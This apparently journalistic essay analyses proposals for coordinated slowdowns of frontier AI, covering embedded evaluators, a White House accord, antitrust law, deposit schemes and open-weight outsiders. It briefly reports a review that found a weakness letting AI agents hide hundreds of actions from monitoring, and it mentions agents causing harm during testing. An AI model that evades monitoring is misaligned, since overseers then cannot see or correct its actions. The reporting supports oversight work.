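On September 12, Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a three-step remedy in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The first step would place independent evaluators inside AI companies, with continuing access to internal systems, training processes and safety practices, similar to what employees have (Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*). The second would be coordination within the industry, and the third would be coordination between countries. Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what others did, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match it.

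Evaluators of this kind can find weaknesses that a company has missed. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, announced on October 22 that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One of them could have let AI agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had repaired every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations hadn't verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Access therefore makes a breach easier to see only if the evaluators can return and are free to publish what they find, and even then it doesn't penalise the company for the breach.

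The White House Accord on Super Intelligence has a similar gap. Executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page accord on September 29. They agreed to internal controls, an internal team to check those controls, an independent external auditor and board oversight (Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026)). The accord is voluntary, and President Trump described it as self-policing. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make it binding.

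According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies and the administration set dates on December 3 for several steps. Each company is to form its internal team and hire an auditor by December 31, 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies "will aim to" have a board committee review compliance by the same day. These steps concern how companies monitor their models, and none affects when a company may release one. An auditor could still be useful for a later agreement on release dates, since a trustee holding deposits would need someone to report what a developer had done.

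### Competition law

An agreement between rivals to wait may be illegal under the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, which forbids competitors to agree to reduce output. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that courts could treat an agreement to slow AI development as one to restrict output or innovation, and that an existing statute for joint research gives only partial protection. In Qi's example, the deposit scheme raises each developer's profit by about two-thirds, from 0.215 to 0.358, so a court might doubt that the developers' purpose was to benefit the public.

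Authorities have good reason to be suspicious of agreements to delay, because a cartel's delay and a safety delay can look the same. Suppose launching a new model costs a developer 10 and takes 15 in profit from its rival. If both launch, each wins 15 and loses 15, so each ends up 10 worse off. An agreement not to launch would save each developer 10 and deprive users of two better models, whether or not the models were dangerous.

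On September 18 four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on behalf of other subscribers, as Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. They argue that the companies agreed on September 12 to slow down, when Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis publicly supported Amodei's essay within hours of its publication. They also cite a July statement, signed by senior employees of several laboratories, about the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". The plaintiffs will have to prove that the companies agreed to this, and several executives praising the same essay may not amount to an agreement.

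The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down on its own, but in Qi's example that achieves little if two or more rivals keep racing. A joint agreement would work but risks a lawsuit.

Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver that would let competing laboratories discuss joint limits on the pace of development (Miller (2026), *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). AI companies then asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption (Koenig (2026), *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson answered that regulation plus an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would protect the leading companies from new competitors.

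Other officials think existing law already allows cooperation on safety. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, who sees no need for an exemption because the law doesn't prohibit legitimate work on safety. The division's current head, Stanley Woodward, offered to meet any lab with a concern. He pointed to a 2014 policy statement under which companies can share technical information about cyber threats without much legal risk. But the statement doesn't settle whether companies may coordinate release dates. Developers could ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan in advance.

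How companies frame an agreement may matter as much as their aim. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge says in Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* that competition economists look at whether an agreement cuts output before they look at its purpose. He thinks the laboratories should have proposed shared safety protocols, with slower releases as a side effect. David Lawrence, a former policy director at the antitrust division, argues that an agreement that prevents a catastrophe increases output in the long run and is lawful if the restriction is only a necessary part of wider cooperation.

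A shared standard can also do harm if companies treat it as a maximum. Carmakers that had worked together on cleaner exhaust technology agreed not to do better than the law required, and the European Commission fined them about $1 billion for it. An agreement between AI developers would be safer, legally and in practice, if it set a minimum amount of testing and left each company free to do more.

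The legal status of a coordinated slowdown was still unsettled in the autumn. On November 17, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was asking contributors to its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether such a slowdown should count as ordinary safety cooperation or needs special protection.

### Developers outside the agreement

An agreement binds only the developers that join it. Like a one-sided promise, it still works with one outsider in Qi's example, but two outsiders would race each other as if there were no agreement. The leading developers include several American companies and their Chinese competitors, and American courts would struggle to enforce a deposit against a company with no assets in the United States.

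A deposit based on lost sales might not deter open-weight developers, because they give their models away. Forfeiting the deposit would also punish a breach without undoing it, since nobody can recall published weights.

An agreement to delay release can usefully last only until developers outside it catch up. Open-weight models are about four months behind, so if the leading developers jointly held back a model for three months, users and defenders would have time to prepare before an equivalent became free to download. If they held it back for a year, attackers would have a substitute for the last eight months, and the leaders would have lost customers to it.

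That calculation assumes that the outsiders keep up their pace while the leaders wait. They may slow down, because a follower can learn from a released model by copying its outputs and seeing which methods work. Delaying the leaders' release might then delay the followers too, making the useful period longer than four months. The period would be shorter if talented staff and customers moved to the outsiders during the delay.

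### The case against slowing down

Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, responded to Amodei's call without endorsing it. According to Clubic, he argued that laboratories already have a strong incentive to correct their models' behaviour because customers won't buy a dangerous product. He also distinguished refusing to build better cars from refusing to sell faster ones until they are safe. On that view, a developer should delay a release when it has a reason to, but keep developing.

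His argument about customers is convincing only for harms to the customers themselves, since other victims can't respond by refusing to buy. The distinction between building and selling is useful for release dates, but it doesn't protect against a model that causes harm during testing, as OpenAI's agents did.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, accuses Anthropic and OpenAI of forming a duopoly and calls the request for an exemption a pretext for a cartel. The timing gives critics some grounds for suspicion, because both companies had filed confidentially over the summer for stock-market listings at values of $1 trillion or more. A slowdown that newer companies also had to follow would protect the two companies' position, and Bergmayer suggests that companies sometimes invite regulation to hold back competitors. He also acknowledges that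 they may simply be cautious before a listing.

The plaintiffs in the California case oppose a private slowdown because they think it would make AI less safe. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, says AI will "quickly spin out of human control" if the most powerful companies manage safety through agreements among themselves. His objection applies less to an agreement that a public body supervises, with public terms and a right for new companies to join. Such an agreement would also be harder to use as a cartel, because the supervisor could end the delay when tests found nothing wrong.

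People who doubt the danger object that a joint delay keeps useful models from everyone and may prevent no harm. A fixed end date limits that loss, but a developer that had promised only to wait until March could release its model that month regardless of what its tests had found.
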